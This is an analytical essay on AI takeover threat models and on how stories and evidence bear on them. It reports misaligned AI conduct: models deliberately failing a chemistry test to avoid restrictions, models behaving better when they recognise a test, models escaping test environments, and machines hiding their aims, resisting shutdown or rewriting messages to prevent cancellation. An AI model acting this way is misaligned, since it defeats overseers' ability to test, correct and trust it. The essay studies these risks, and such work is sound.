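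*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, tells two stories. In the first, companies and governments use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, because that is what they can train it to do, and no machine plots against anyone. Reported crimes are easier to measure than safety, for example, and profit is easier to measure than benefit to customers. At first, improving the measure also serves the real aim. As the systems improve, they find ways to raise the measure without serving the aim, and people who object need help from similar systems to understand what is going on. Investors own ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, and their advisers persuade them that they have succeeded.

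This is close to what researchers later called *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions come to depend on AI. In Christiano's other story, some programs seek influence because doing so helped them do well in training. Many systems fail together during a war or some other shock, again without a mastermind, and people can't recover.

Christiano gives no dates and names no company, so nobody could grade his essay as Lifland and Kokotajlo graded theirs. People in 2026 chase bad measures everywhere, but they did so long before computers, so this is little evidence that his first story is coming true. That story doesn't depend on a secret being kept for years, however. Investigators in *AI 2027* can catch copies of Agent-4 lying by questioning them separately, whereas in Christiano's first story they could read every machine's thoughts and find no plan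 to take over.

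## Could control be lost before anyone can tell?

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of their future before they have any way of knowing it, which resembles the already-won twist. In Christiano's first story, this happens without a deceitful machine, while other researchers fear a machine that lies extremely well. The two versions are different enough that a person could sensibly accept one and reject the other.

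### The date that matters

In *The date of AI Takeover*, written in 2020, five years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thinks people who worry about AI should plan their careers around the *point of no return*, after which they can no longer do much to change the outcome. A plan that takes a decade to produce results is useless if that point comes sooner. It comes before AI systems hold political power, and it may pass without any visible sign. It might also come years before the milestones that forecasters usually watch for, such as the world economy doubling in four years.

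He gives three examples. In the first, a company has built a superhuman AI and keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to give it the right aims, and competitors will soon release their own. Conquest may take years, but there is no time left to convince those competitors. In the second, many weak AIs have spread through the economy, and they make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI needs only one strong ability, persuasion. AI tools have made politics so tribal that no government or company will listen to a warning, or the people who would have warned them no longer think clearly.

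No AI has to hide anything in these examples, and in the second and third no AI needs a plan of its own. The people in them might know that they had lost control, but they couldn't point to a particular event as the moment they lost it.

One reader, commenting on *The date of AI Takeover*, accepted the practical advice but objected to the idea of a date. Suppose someone drops a one-kilogram ball. Nobody can say when it becomes too late to stop the ball without knowing what they would stop it with. Gravity adds 9.8 units of momentum each second, so if the only tool is a net that breaks above 49 units, there are five seconds to catch the ball. A net twice as strong would leave ten seconds for the same fall.

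The commenter expected people to lose influence over AI continuously, with no single moment when everything went wrong. In the commenter's view, some was lost when OpenAI started, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem. The commenter suggested that a little was even lost when Samuel Butler and the computing pioneer Charles Babbage turned out to be two different people.

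Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the date when a particular group loses most of the influence it has now, so earlier losses don't count. His post had also allowed that control might be lost over several years, and that this might already have begun. Defined this way, the point of no return is still useful for planning a career, but it is much less like a historical fact, since a president, an engineer with access to the machine and a blogger may all have different dates. Anyone who announces that the point has passed should be able to say for whom, and which remedies they have ruled out.

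Such an announcement could also help make itself true. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as when a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. If the people best placed to act on AI decide it is too late, they may stop trying while they could still succeed.

### A machine that waits

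Bostrom described the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence*, partly as an objection to an obvious safety plan in which developers keep an AI in a closed test environment and release it only if it behaves well there. A friendly AI will behave well, but so will an unfriendly AI that understands its situation, because it can expect its makers to correct or delete it if it misbehaves. The test catches only unfriendly machines that are not intelligent enough to understand their situation, and there should be fewer of those as AI improves. A long run of good results can therefore make people more confident without giving them much reason to be.

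The argument assumes a machine with stable aims that reach well beyond its current task, which training might not produce. Abilities also tend to develop gradually, so a model that will one day lie flawlessly should first lie badly enough for people to catch it. That is reassuring only if they then fix the cause, which the company in *AI 2027* doesn't do.

A machine waiting to take over would have trouble judging when it is strong enough to act, because its makers control much of what it sees. They can stage a false opportunity, such as an apparent security flaw that gives no real access, and watch what it does. Like Gwern's Clippy, a real machine might never be sure of its situation. This protection weakens as models get better at recognising staged situations.

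### Losing without an opponent

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any AI being treacherous. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more importantly because these systems need people to run them. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a world without it.

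Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of its output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it.

If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, all of these restraints weaken together, even if nobody intends it. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that does so worries that its rivals won't. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on the profits of AI might behave the same way. Sharing those profits with people who no longer have jobs would support them, but it would also make them dependent on a government that no longer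 needed their work or taxes.

In the early stages, people might grow richer, crime might fall and public services might improve, while people's share of the decisions shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer obtain land, energy or other necessities, might come later, when they have little left to bargain with.

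The strongest doubts about this argument concern who would lose power. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that if wages vanish, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are people. AIs could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax anything the AIs earned. People with money would still decide which films and songs made a profit. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If their AIs were honest, they would hear in good time that they were about to lose power, and the group is small enough to strike a deal.

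Most people might still lose their influence, but to other people. The notes include a guess that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in human hands.

This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose, though it relies heavily on ownership. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The argument also assumes that powerful people will want honest advice. Companies and governments will run much of the AI, and an assistant that faithfully serves a company serves the public only as far as the company does. The notes also present a case for the other side, in which about twenty companies compete to sell AIs that flatter their users, and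 customers come to avoid the AIs that warn them. Their writer found this case more convincing than expected.

Another question in the same notes is why anyone should work on the problem now, when a slow loss gives people years to study it and they could use powerful AI to help. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it. He expects people to resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike over AI, among other things, in 2023. He also expects America, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds, so one country could take warning from another's troubles.

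People who lose their jobs are likely to notice, which makes an entirely silent version of gradual disempowerment hard to believe. The weavers noticed too, and revolted, but Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state with AI surveillance and automated police could foresee unrest and stop it. Everyone would know from the resistance that something was wrong, but they might not have the power to change it.

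### Four claims in one twist

The twist that the machine has already won depends on four claims: the machine hides its abilities, it hides its aims, it really holds control, and nobody can take that control back. The serious accounts don't combine all four.

| Account | Hides its abilities | Hides its aims | Holds control | Beyond reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict", if Calvin is right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
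| Bostrom's machine before it turns | Possibly | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo's persuasion example | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | No need to | No need to | Spread across many AIs and institutions | Eventually |

Bostrom's machine is dangerous while it waits, but people could still switch it off if they knew they should. In Kokotajlo's persuasion example, people have lost their chance to change course even though no machine has gained control. Asimov could combine all four claims because he was writing fiction set in 2052 and could make them all true.

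Evidence for one of these claims may therefore have little bearing on the others. A chatbot that deliberately fails a mathematics test has hidden an ability, but it doesn't govern anybody. A navigation app influences the routes of millions of drivers without hiding any aims, and the drivers could go back to using maps.

It is hard to recognise who really has control, because it shows only when people and the machine want different things. A president who always follows an adviser's recommendations may be a puppet or may just have a very good adviser, and an observer can't tell which until the president tries to reject a recommendation.

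### What silence is worth

Suppose someone claims that an AI has already won and is hiding it, and then months pass and nothing strange happens. Whether this supports the claim depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, and a ratio below 1 makes it less probable.

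The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic. The starting probability of a hidden takeover is 1%. If there has been no takeover, there is still a 5% chance of a visible sign, such as a series of odd failures with an innocent cause, and so a 95% chance of silence. If *s* is the chance that a real takeover would stay silent, then the probability of a takeover after silence is

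0.01*s* ÷ (0.01*s* + 0.99 × 0.95).

| | A hidden takeover never shows | A hidden takeover shows 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of silence if there is a takeover | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of silence if there is none | 95% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| Probability after silence | about 1.05% | about 0.42% |
| Probability after a visible sign | 0% | about 10.8% |

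If takeovers often produce visible signs, seeing no sign cuts the probability of one by more than half, and seeing a sign multiplies it by almost eleven. Even after a sign, a false alarm remains much more likely than a takeover, because takeovers were much rarer than false alarms to begin with. If takeovers never produce visible signs, seeing none barely changes the probability.

The slight rise in that case comes from the missing false alarms. A machine that suppressed every sign would suppress innocent oddities too, so their complete absence is weak evidence of such a machine. Ninety independent periods of perfect silence would raise the probability from 1% to about 50%. A competent machine would avoid this by leaving the usual number of oddities in place. Its chance of silence would then also be 95%, the ratio would be exactly 1, and the probability would stay at 1% however long anyone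 watched. If the theory fits every observation equally well, no observation can refute or support it.

Yudkowsky discussed a real case of this kind of reasoning in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007). In February 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese-Americans. When someone pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and took it to mean that a hidden group was waiting for the right moment. The United States interned Japanese-Americans during the war.

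Yudkowsky accepts that a secret group might well wait, but the absence of sabotage is still more likely if no such group exists. His general rule is that if seeing a sign would make a claim more probable, not seeing it must make the claim at least slightly less probable. This follows because the starting 1% in the table's right-hand column is an average of 10.8% and 0.42%, weighted by how likely each observation is, so one figure can't be above 1% unless the other is below it. The rule also holds for the version in which the takeover never shows, because a sign would be evidence against that version.

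Some readers of *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* defended Warren, suggesting that he may have had other grounds for believing in a spy network, in which case silence would suggest a disciplined one. Suppose the original 1% is split equally between a takeover that never shows and one that shows 60% of the time. After silence, the probability of any takeover falls to about 0.74%, while the hidden kind's share of that probability rises from half to about 71%. A believer who observes silence should therefore think that the enemy, if there is one, is more likely to be subtle, but should also be less sure that there is an enemy.

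### Making a hidden victory show itself

People can test for a hidden takeover instead of waiting for a sign of one. A useful test is one that an honest system would probably pass and a system that had secretly taken control would probably fail.

Testers can look for hidden abilities by briefly training a model on a task it seems unable to do. If it becomes expert after a handful of examples, it probably had the ability already. Testers can look for hidden aims by questioning separate copies of a model and comparing the answers, or by setting tests it can't distinguish from ordinary work. They need instruments that the model can't alter, as Clymer's story showed.

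A test of control has to create a conflict. Officials could overrule an AI on something that matters to its supposed aims, then see whether their decision is carried out or somehow fails every time. A tax office could switch off its AI for a week to find out whether the staff can still collect taxes. If they can't, the office depends on the AI in a way its managers may have denied, though this doesn't have to mean there is a plot. The test would cost money and annoy people, so managers have a reason never to run it.

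Gradual disempowerment needs different measurements because no one is responsible for it who could be questioned. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how much money AIs spend without supervision, and the proportion of major company decisions they make. They would also track how complicated laws become and whether elections still change what governments do. These figures could change long before anyone lost a job or the right to vote, but they are hard to interpret. Laws have also grown complicated for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company that lets software order its office supplies has delegated many decisions but very little power. Kulveit and colleagues admit that they often lack an outside standard for judging how well a society serves its members, and they leave open where the critical thresholds lie.

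### Evidence on concealment and control

Real AI models have also tried to hide their abilities. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers put models in situations where secretly breaking a rule would help them reach a goal. In one, a model read that a high score on a chemistry test would count against its release, and it deliberately gave some wrong answers. The researchers could see this plan in the model's written reasoning.

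Extra training made such behaviour much rarer. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and models behaved better when they recognised a test. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the models knew they were being tested. This makes Bostrom's problem practical, because a clean test result is weaker evidence about a model that knows it is in a test. The results don't show that the models had a lasting aim to protect, since a model can learn what tests reward without planning anything for afterwards.

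Nothing in the study suggests that the models controlled anything. The researchers chose the situations, read the models' reasoning and retrained the models. A machine that secretly held power would have had good reason to prevent this. Someone could defend the theory by saying that the machine allowed the exposure to make people feel safe, but the theory would then fit any observation, which has the drawback already described.

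Whether people could take back control they had lost depends partly on how much AI still needs them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes *Understanding AI*, debate when AI could keep itself going if every human died. It would have to mine quartz, make chips, repair power stations and build more machines to do this work. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Cotra says companies are already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but agrees that they aren't very useful yet. Lee adds that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in the heads of the people who work there.

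As long as that is true, an AI that wiped out humanity would soon stop working too. But it might still rule over people. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work it can't. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions and hopes they would refuse. Refusing would depend on being able to act together, which Kokotajlo's persuasion tools would prevent. People could therefore lose control for good while AI still needs them.

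Building enough mines, factories and robots to replace human labour would be difficult to hide. Cotra also considers a route in which a superintelligence designs tiny machines that copy themselves. That would be much less visible, but it requires a superintelligence first, and she and Lee disagree about how quickly one could invent such machines.

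## What a story can and cannot show about real risk

A newspaper report that a bridge has collapsed is evidence that it did, because the paper probably wouldn't have printed the report if the bridge were still standing. But a takeover story's author could have written the same ending whether a real takeover was certain, unlikely or impossible. The story of Skynet's nuclear war therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it should barely change a reader's estimate of how likely such a war is.

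*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that people wrongly treat stories as evidence about real AI. When Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half of them began by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the films, but they reasoned as if the events had really happened somewhere else. For example, when someone suggested building a very smart AI, someone else would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

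Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence. In an argument about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody said that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vernor Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Tunç didn't exist. The only real fact was that Vinge had chosen to write him that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what Vinge expected to happen. An author's choice can still be weak evidence of the author's opinion, and Vinge's opinion was worth having. But his essays are better evidence of it, because in them he could give his reasons and say how sure he was.

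A novelist can't easily express doubt about what happens in the plot. Yudkowsky parodies the attempt with a hero who enters an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%, with the other 5% spread over weapons too minor to list. Readers probably wouldn't enjoy a book written this way, but an honest forecast also assigns probabilities to several possibilities, whereas a novel usually describes only one.

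Yudkowsky also argues that anyone who starts by asking "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" has skipped most of the work. One *bit* of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He treats the film's idea that AIs will keep people in capsules as so specific that it starts 100 bits down, at odds of one to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are still only one to four, but five more bits make them eight to one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to show that the idea deserves attention. The figure of 100 is rhetorical, since nobody knows how to measure in bits how specific a film's scenario is, but the Wachowskis did pick this future out of an enormous number of others because it would make a good film.

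Yudkowsky himself later wrote a story with Soares, the one about Sable. A reader has accused one of his fictional dialogues of generalising from fictional evidence, arguing that the invented setting makes its refutations look stronger than they are.

### Why details persuade

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. People often judge otherwise, a mistake psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1983, drawing partly on an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul the year before. Their 115 participants were mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend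 relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although its version required an extra event.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with a question about oil and in a separate test in which 245 students estimated the risk of a flood.

| Outcome in 1983 | Average estimate | The same outcome with a cause added | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two powers suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
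| Oil consumption in the US falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 | 3.1% |

Each person saw only one version, so no forecaster contradicted himself. Some people in the first group may not have thought of Poland, and if so, reading about it would have given them a good reason to raise their estimates. But the two averages can't both be right. Either the first group underrated the general risk because it lacked imagination, or the second overrated a particular story because the story made sense. The experiment doesn't show which. A takeover story could likewise alert readers to a risk they had overlooked or lead them to overrate the events it describes.

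A stated motive makes an event seem more likely, just as a stated cause does. In another of the experiments, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a secretive businessman. Some read that he had killed an employee, and others that he had done so to stop the employee talking to the police. The second group ranked the killing as more likely, although their version ruled out revenge, self-defence and every other motive. In the same way, an AI takeover seems more likely when a novelist explains why the machine turned on its makers.

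In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises forecasters to be wary of the word "and", and to cut their estimates by a factor of at least four when it joins two whole events. The advice also applies to scenarios with citations, such as AI 2027. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Marcus says it is very effective as fiction and reads like a thriller but looks like science, with interactive graphs and numerous citations. A citation can make one step more probable, but readers can still overestimate the whole scenario if they forget that the other steps have to happen too.

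The arithmetic is simple. These figures are only illustrations. Suppose a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. A seventh step at 80% would reduce this to 21%, even if it filled an awkward gap in the plot. The detail that makes the story more convincing also makes it less probable.

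Sceptics can misuse this calculation by splitting a story into twelve steps instead of six and giving each one 80%, which makes the whole story only 7% likely. But an AI that has already copied itself to an outside computer is very likely to hide the copy, so 99% may be a better estimate for that step.

### Many unlikely routes

It is also a mistake to reject a risk because one story about it is improbable. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that ten independent routes lead to a takeover and each has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

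1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or about 40%. A critic could correctly call each of the ten stories very unlikely and still be badly wrong about the danger.

Tversky and Kahneman expected people who judge probability by imagining a scenario to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. In one of their examples, a planner underrates the chance that a careful plan will fail, because each stage is easy to picture going well and no particular accident seems worth worrying about. In the same way, a reader may overrate a detailed takeover story and underrate the chance of losing control of AI in some way that nobody has written about.

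The 40% depends heavily on the routes being independent, which real ones would not be, because nearly all of them need an AI that is both very capable and misaligned. If the ten routes share a condition that has a 50% chance of being met, and each then has a 10% chance of succeeding, every route still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 33%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 5%. Writing more stories does not increase the danger. The stories of Clippy, U3, Agent-5 and Sable all rely on machines whose thoughts people can't read, so in that respect they are closer to one route than to four.

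An objection to a takeover story matters more when it rules out more routes to takeover. A biologist who showed that Sable's pandemic couldn't work would rule out one route. LeCun's claim that an AI would have no desire to take control would, if right, rule out every route in which a machine wants power. It would not rule out gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone wanting to take control.

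### Arguments that a story can support

In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good described the cycle of self-improvement that Bostrom later wrote about, and called it an "intelligence explosion". He found it curious that people so seldom raised the idea outside science fiction. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes his remark that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Good made his own argument for an idea that novelists already took for granted, rather than offering a novel as proof.

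A story can show that a chain of events is coherent, which answers the objection that a takeover is impossible because no one could describe how it would happen. This is a modest achievement, and it depends on the author filling in the steps. Clymer explains how U3 hides from the people watching it, and an engineer can look for mistakes in the explanation. Brown's "Answer" has a bolt of lightning in place of such an explanation, so an engineer has nothing to check.

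Fiction is better at exposing a hidden assumption. A reader might start "With Folded Hands" believing that any robot built to serve people and guard them from harm would be safe. That claim covers every such robot, including ones nobody has built, so a single conceivable exception refutes it. Williamson's humanoids are such an exception even though he made them up, and philosophers use invented cases in the same way. But the exception shows only that the rule can fail, not that real robots will probably ban sharp tools, as his humanoids do.

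A well-known story also gives people a shared example. Shepherd's example of a child who has to hire an adult to run a company takes a minute to describe, and afterwards everyone in the room can talk about the treacherous turn without defining it. But people also take on the example's incidental details. Yudkowsky complains that anyone who brings up the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains with computers in their brains, also brings in coldness and black leather, as though these had been observed in real users of such devices.

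Finally, a story can suggest signs to watch for. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) describes an urgent public debate about AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that escaped their testing environments and hacked into other companies' systems. *Bayeswatch a retrospective*, in which a writer looks back on his own AI stories, notes that a misaligned AI breaking out of containment was science fiction when he wrote them. Escape is a step in many takeover plots, and it has now happened in some form.

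This should raise a reader's estimate of how likely such plots are, but perhaps by less than it seems. In the illustration with six steps, if the first step comes true, the chance of the whole plot rises only from 26% to about 33%, because the other five still have to happen. The increase would be larger if the first step had seemed very unlikely, or if it made the later ones more likely. An escape by a model that was trying to do well on a test is much weaker evidence about the later steps than an escape by a model that was trying to gain power.

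### How older science fiction did

Yu quotes with approval the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin's view that "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." On this view, Čapek was writing about the factories and armies of his own time, so asking whether he was right about robots misses the point. Yu is more interested in what living in some future would be like than in how accurately an author foresaw it, but still became curious about which stories had got AI right.

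Yu scored each story on fifteen features of how AI actually developed. Five concern how people made AI, such as by training it on large amounts of data and human feedback. Six concern its abilities, including how uneven they are, and four concern its use, including who sells it and how it affects society. The table lists the five works with the highest overall scores (out of 100) and their scores in each category (out of 10).

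| Work | Overall | Making | Abilities | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 65 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 62 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 61 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Robert A. Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 61 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 60 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

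Chiang's characters spend years teaching and correcting digital creatures for a company that then collapses, and they struggle to pay for moving the creatures to a newer platform. Yu says this feels less like science fiction than like software. Heinlein's computer, Mike, helps to run a revolution on the Moon but can't reliably tell whether a joke is funny. Two friends grade batches of jokes from his collection of more than eleven thousand so that he can work out what makes a joke funny. Companies now train chatbots partly on human ratings, a method very like the one Heinlein described in 1966.

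All five works, however, scored zero for AI that makes research discoveries, and none scored more than two out of five for *scaling*, the improvement that comes from training bigger models on more data. Yu found no work from before 2017 that clearly described the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, or that predicted chatbots would lead within a few years to agents that discover new mathematics. These gaps matter for takeover stories because *AI 2027* depends on AI that does research. Asimov's Machines, which came out of ten rounds of machines helping to design machines, are closer to that than anything in Yu's top five.

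The ranking is also less firm than it looks. Yu's overall score weights the three categories differently, and a plain average would move *Avogadro Corp* from fifth to second among these five works. Liu's story appeared three years after the transformer, so its generative neural network trained on human writing was closer to observation than to prediction.

A more serious problem is that Yu chose the features after seeing how AI turned out, and looked for them in stories that were already famous. Some of those stories may be famous because they came to look prophetic. If 1,000 stories each had a 1% chance of resembling the future by luck, about ten would, and a list of those ten would look impressive. A fairer test would draw stories at random from each decade and have several people score them independently.

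People disagree even about how to score plain predictions. A reader of Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) complained about the scoring of Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The assessment under discussion had marked the prediction as incorrect, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

### Guide or distraction

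In *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argues that people need science fiction because history no longer offers precedents. He says earlier inventions, from fire to the internet, changed the world but could never have replaced humans altogether. He insists that people read science fiction, and says distant memories of watching *The Terminator* don't count. He recommends William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and the same Chiang novella that Yu put first, so that readers know the full range of outcomes people can imagine.

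The essay also shows the limits of using fiction this way. Elon Musk has said that his ideas about the effects of AI come from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and Ferguson agrees that everyone must read them. He then tells his readers to forget about a utopia of abundance and expect the messy, unintended consequences that another writer foresaw. He may well be right, but the novels can't settle which writer to believe. For that he needs evidence about economies and machines, which was scarce when he turned to fiction.

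Miller's Book Review's *The Way the World Could Be, or the Way the World Is?* defends science fiction as a set of thought experiments, something like an A/B test on the world. Its example is Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, in which a central computer runs the economy and most people have lost their place in society. In a real A/B test, a company shows customers two versions of a product and measures what they do. Vonnegut's novel raises the question of what displaced people would do, but it isn't evidence of the answer, because he made up both the change and its result.

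Other writers think the genre directs attention to the wrong dangers. The philosopher Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, says that people overestimate the danger of an armed, autonomous AI wiping out humanity and massively underestimate present harms, such as deepfakes and the loss of privacy. Spiegel blames this partly on words that science fiction, philosophy and computer science use in different senses. Engineers call a car "autonomous" if it drives without help, but philosophers use the word for a being that makes its own rules, and a reader of takeover stories may expect the car to make its own rules too.

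The confusion over words is worth clearing up, but showing or exaggerating a danger in films doesn't change how likely it is. Anyone who dismisses extermination as something out of a dystopian story is generalising from fictional evidence, just as much as someone who expects it because of such a story.

Eden blames film plots for derailing the debate, but he grants that some science fiction has contributed greatly to understanding how AI might behave. He finds *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* subtler than *The Terminator*. Listening only to scientists wouldn't avoid the problem either. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) writes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the early days of their field, because their theories were vague and they were tempted to profit from the excitement around AI.

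*The sci-fi fantasy behind the Artificial State*, an Indian Express review of a 2026 book by the historian Jill Lepore, reports her view that most technology leaders absorbed science fiction's imagery but missed its warnings. Musk has read Banks, so if Lepore is right, Ferguson's advice to read more won't be enough.

### Questions for reading a takeover story

A reader can learn more from a takeover story by examining its parts separately than by deciding whether to believe it. The table separates the parts of *Avogadro Corp*, in which the e-mail program ELOPe rewrites people's messages to keep its own project from being cancelled.

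| Question | Answer for *Avogadro Corp* |
|---|---|
| Which steps must all happen? | The program predicts replies well. It acquires a goal that requires its own survival. It can change messages before anyone checks them. Staff act on them. Nobody traces the changes. It becomes hard to remove. |
| Which steps could happen another way? | The designer secretly adds the goal, but a different goal could also give the program a reason to survive. It could alter purchase orders instead of e-mail. |
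| What is there mainly for the plot? | One worried designer with a secret and a project about to be cancelled |
| What does the story assume? | That a well-worded message is enough to obtain servers and staff |
| What would people see first? | Resources that nobody remembers requesting |
| Would they see that anyway? | Often, in any large company |
| What would expose or stop it? | A record of messages as people typed them, kept where the program can't change it |

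The first answer lists six steps. Giving each an 80% chance would again produce a 26% chance of all six, but a reader who knows how companies work should choose different numbers. Many offices already let software draft messages, so the third step may be easy to believe. The fourth is more doubtful, because a manager who receives an expensive request may call the person who seems to have sent it.

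The last three answers are the most useful to a company with no opinion about AI takeover. Unexpected servers are a poor warning sign because they usually result from ordinary mix-ups. Comparing the messages people typed with the ones that arrived is a much better test. It would catch ELOPe on the first day, and it would also catch a program that was merely faulty.

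## How takeover stories change the beliefs of readers and officials

Few people check each step of a takeover story while they are enjoying it. They want to know what ELOPe will do next, and it is hard to follow a plot and look for its faults at the same time. Psychologists who study persuasion think this absorption helps a story change people's opinions, even if it contains no argument.

### Lost in a story

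Green and Brock (2000) give the best-known account of absorption in a story in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They call it *narrative transportation*, a state in which attention, feelings and mental images all focus on the story's events. A transported reader may not notice someone entering the room and may temporarily lose touch with facts that contradict the story.

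One explanation of why stories persuade readers builds on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default, and that disbelieving it takes a second step, which requires effort. Someone reading an editorial knows that the writer wants to persuade them, so they compare its claims with what they already know and think of objections. Someone absorbed in a novel has little attention left for this and little wish to stop. Novels also tend to imply claims rather than state them, which gives the reader less to object to. Green and Brock also suggest that stories persuade because their events can feel like the reader's own experience, and because a reader who likes a character may come to share that character's beliefs.

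The researchers measured transportation, or absorption in a story, by asking students how far they agreed with 15 statements, such as that they had wanted to learn how the story ended. In one experiment, 69 students read a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall, then circled "false notes", anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled about four on average, and the less absorbed half more than ten. This fits the theory that absorption makes readers less critical, but the cause could run the other way, since a student who keeps noticing false notes will find it hard to become absorbed.

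Green and Brock therefore tried to change how absorbed people were. In a later experiment, students read about a boy and his dog who are starving on an iceberg but refuse to harm each other. Some read it normally. Others had to look for words too hard for a fourth grader, which made them less absorbed. Everyone then rated statements about loyalty and friendship on a seven-point scale. Agreement with the story's values averaged 4.86 among the normal readers, 4.65 among those looking for hard words and 4.50 among students who hadn't read the story. The story moved opinion by about a third of a point, and the distraction removed more than half of that effect.

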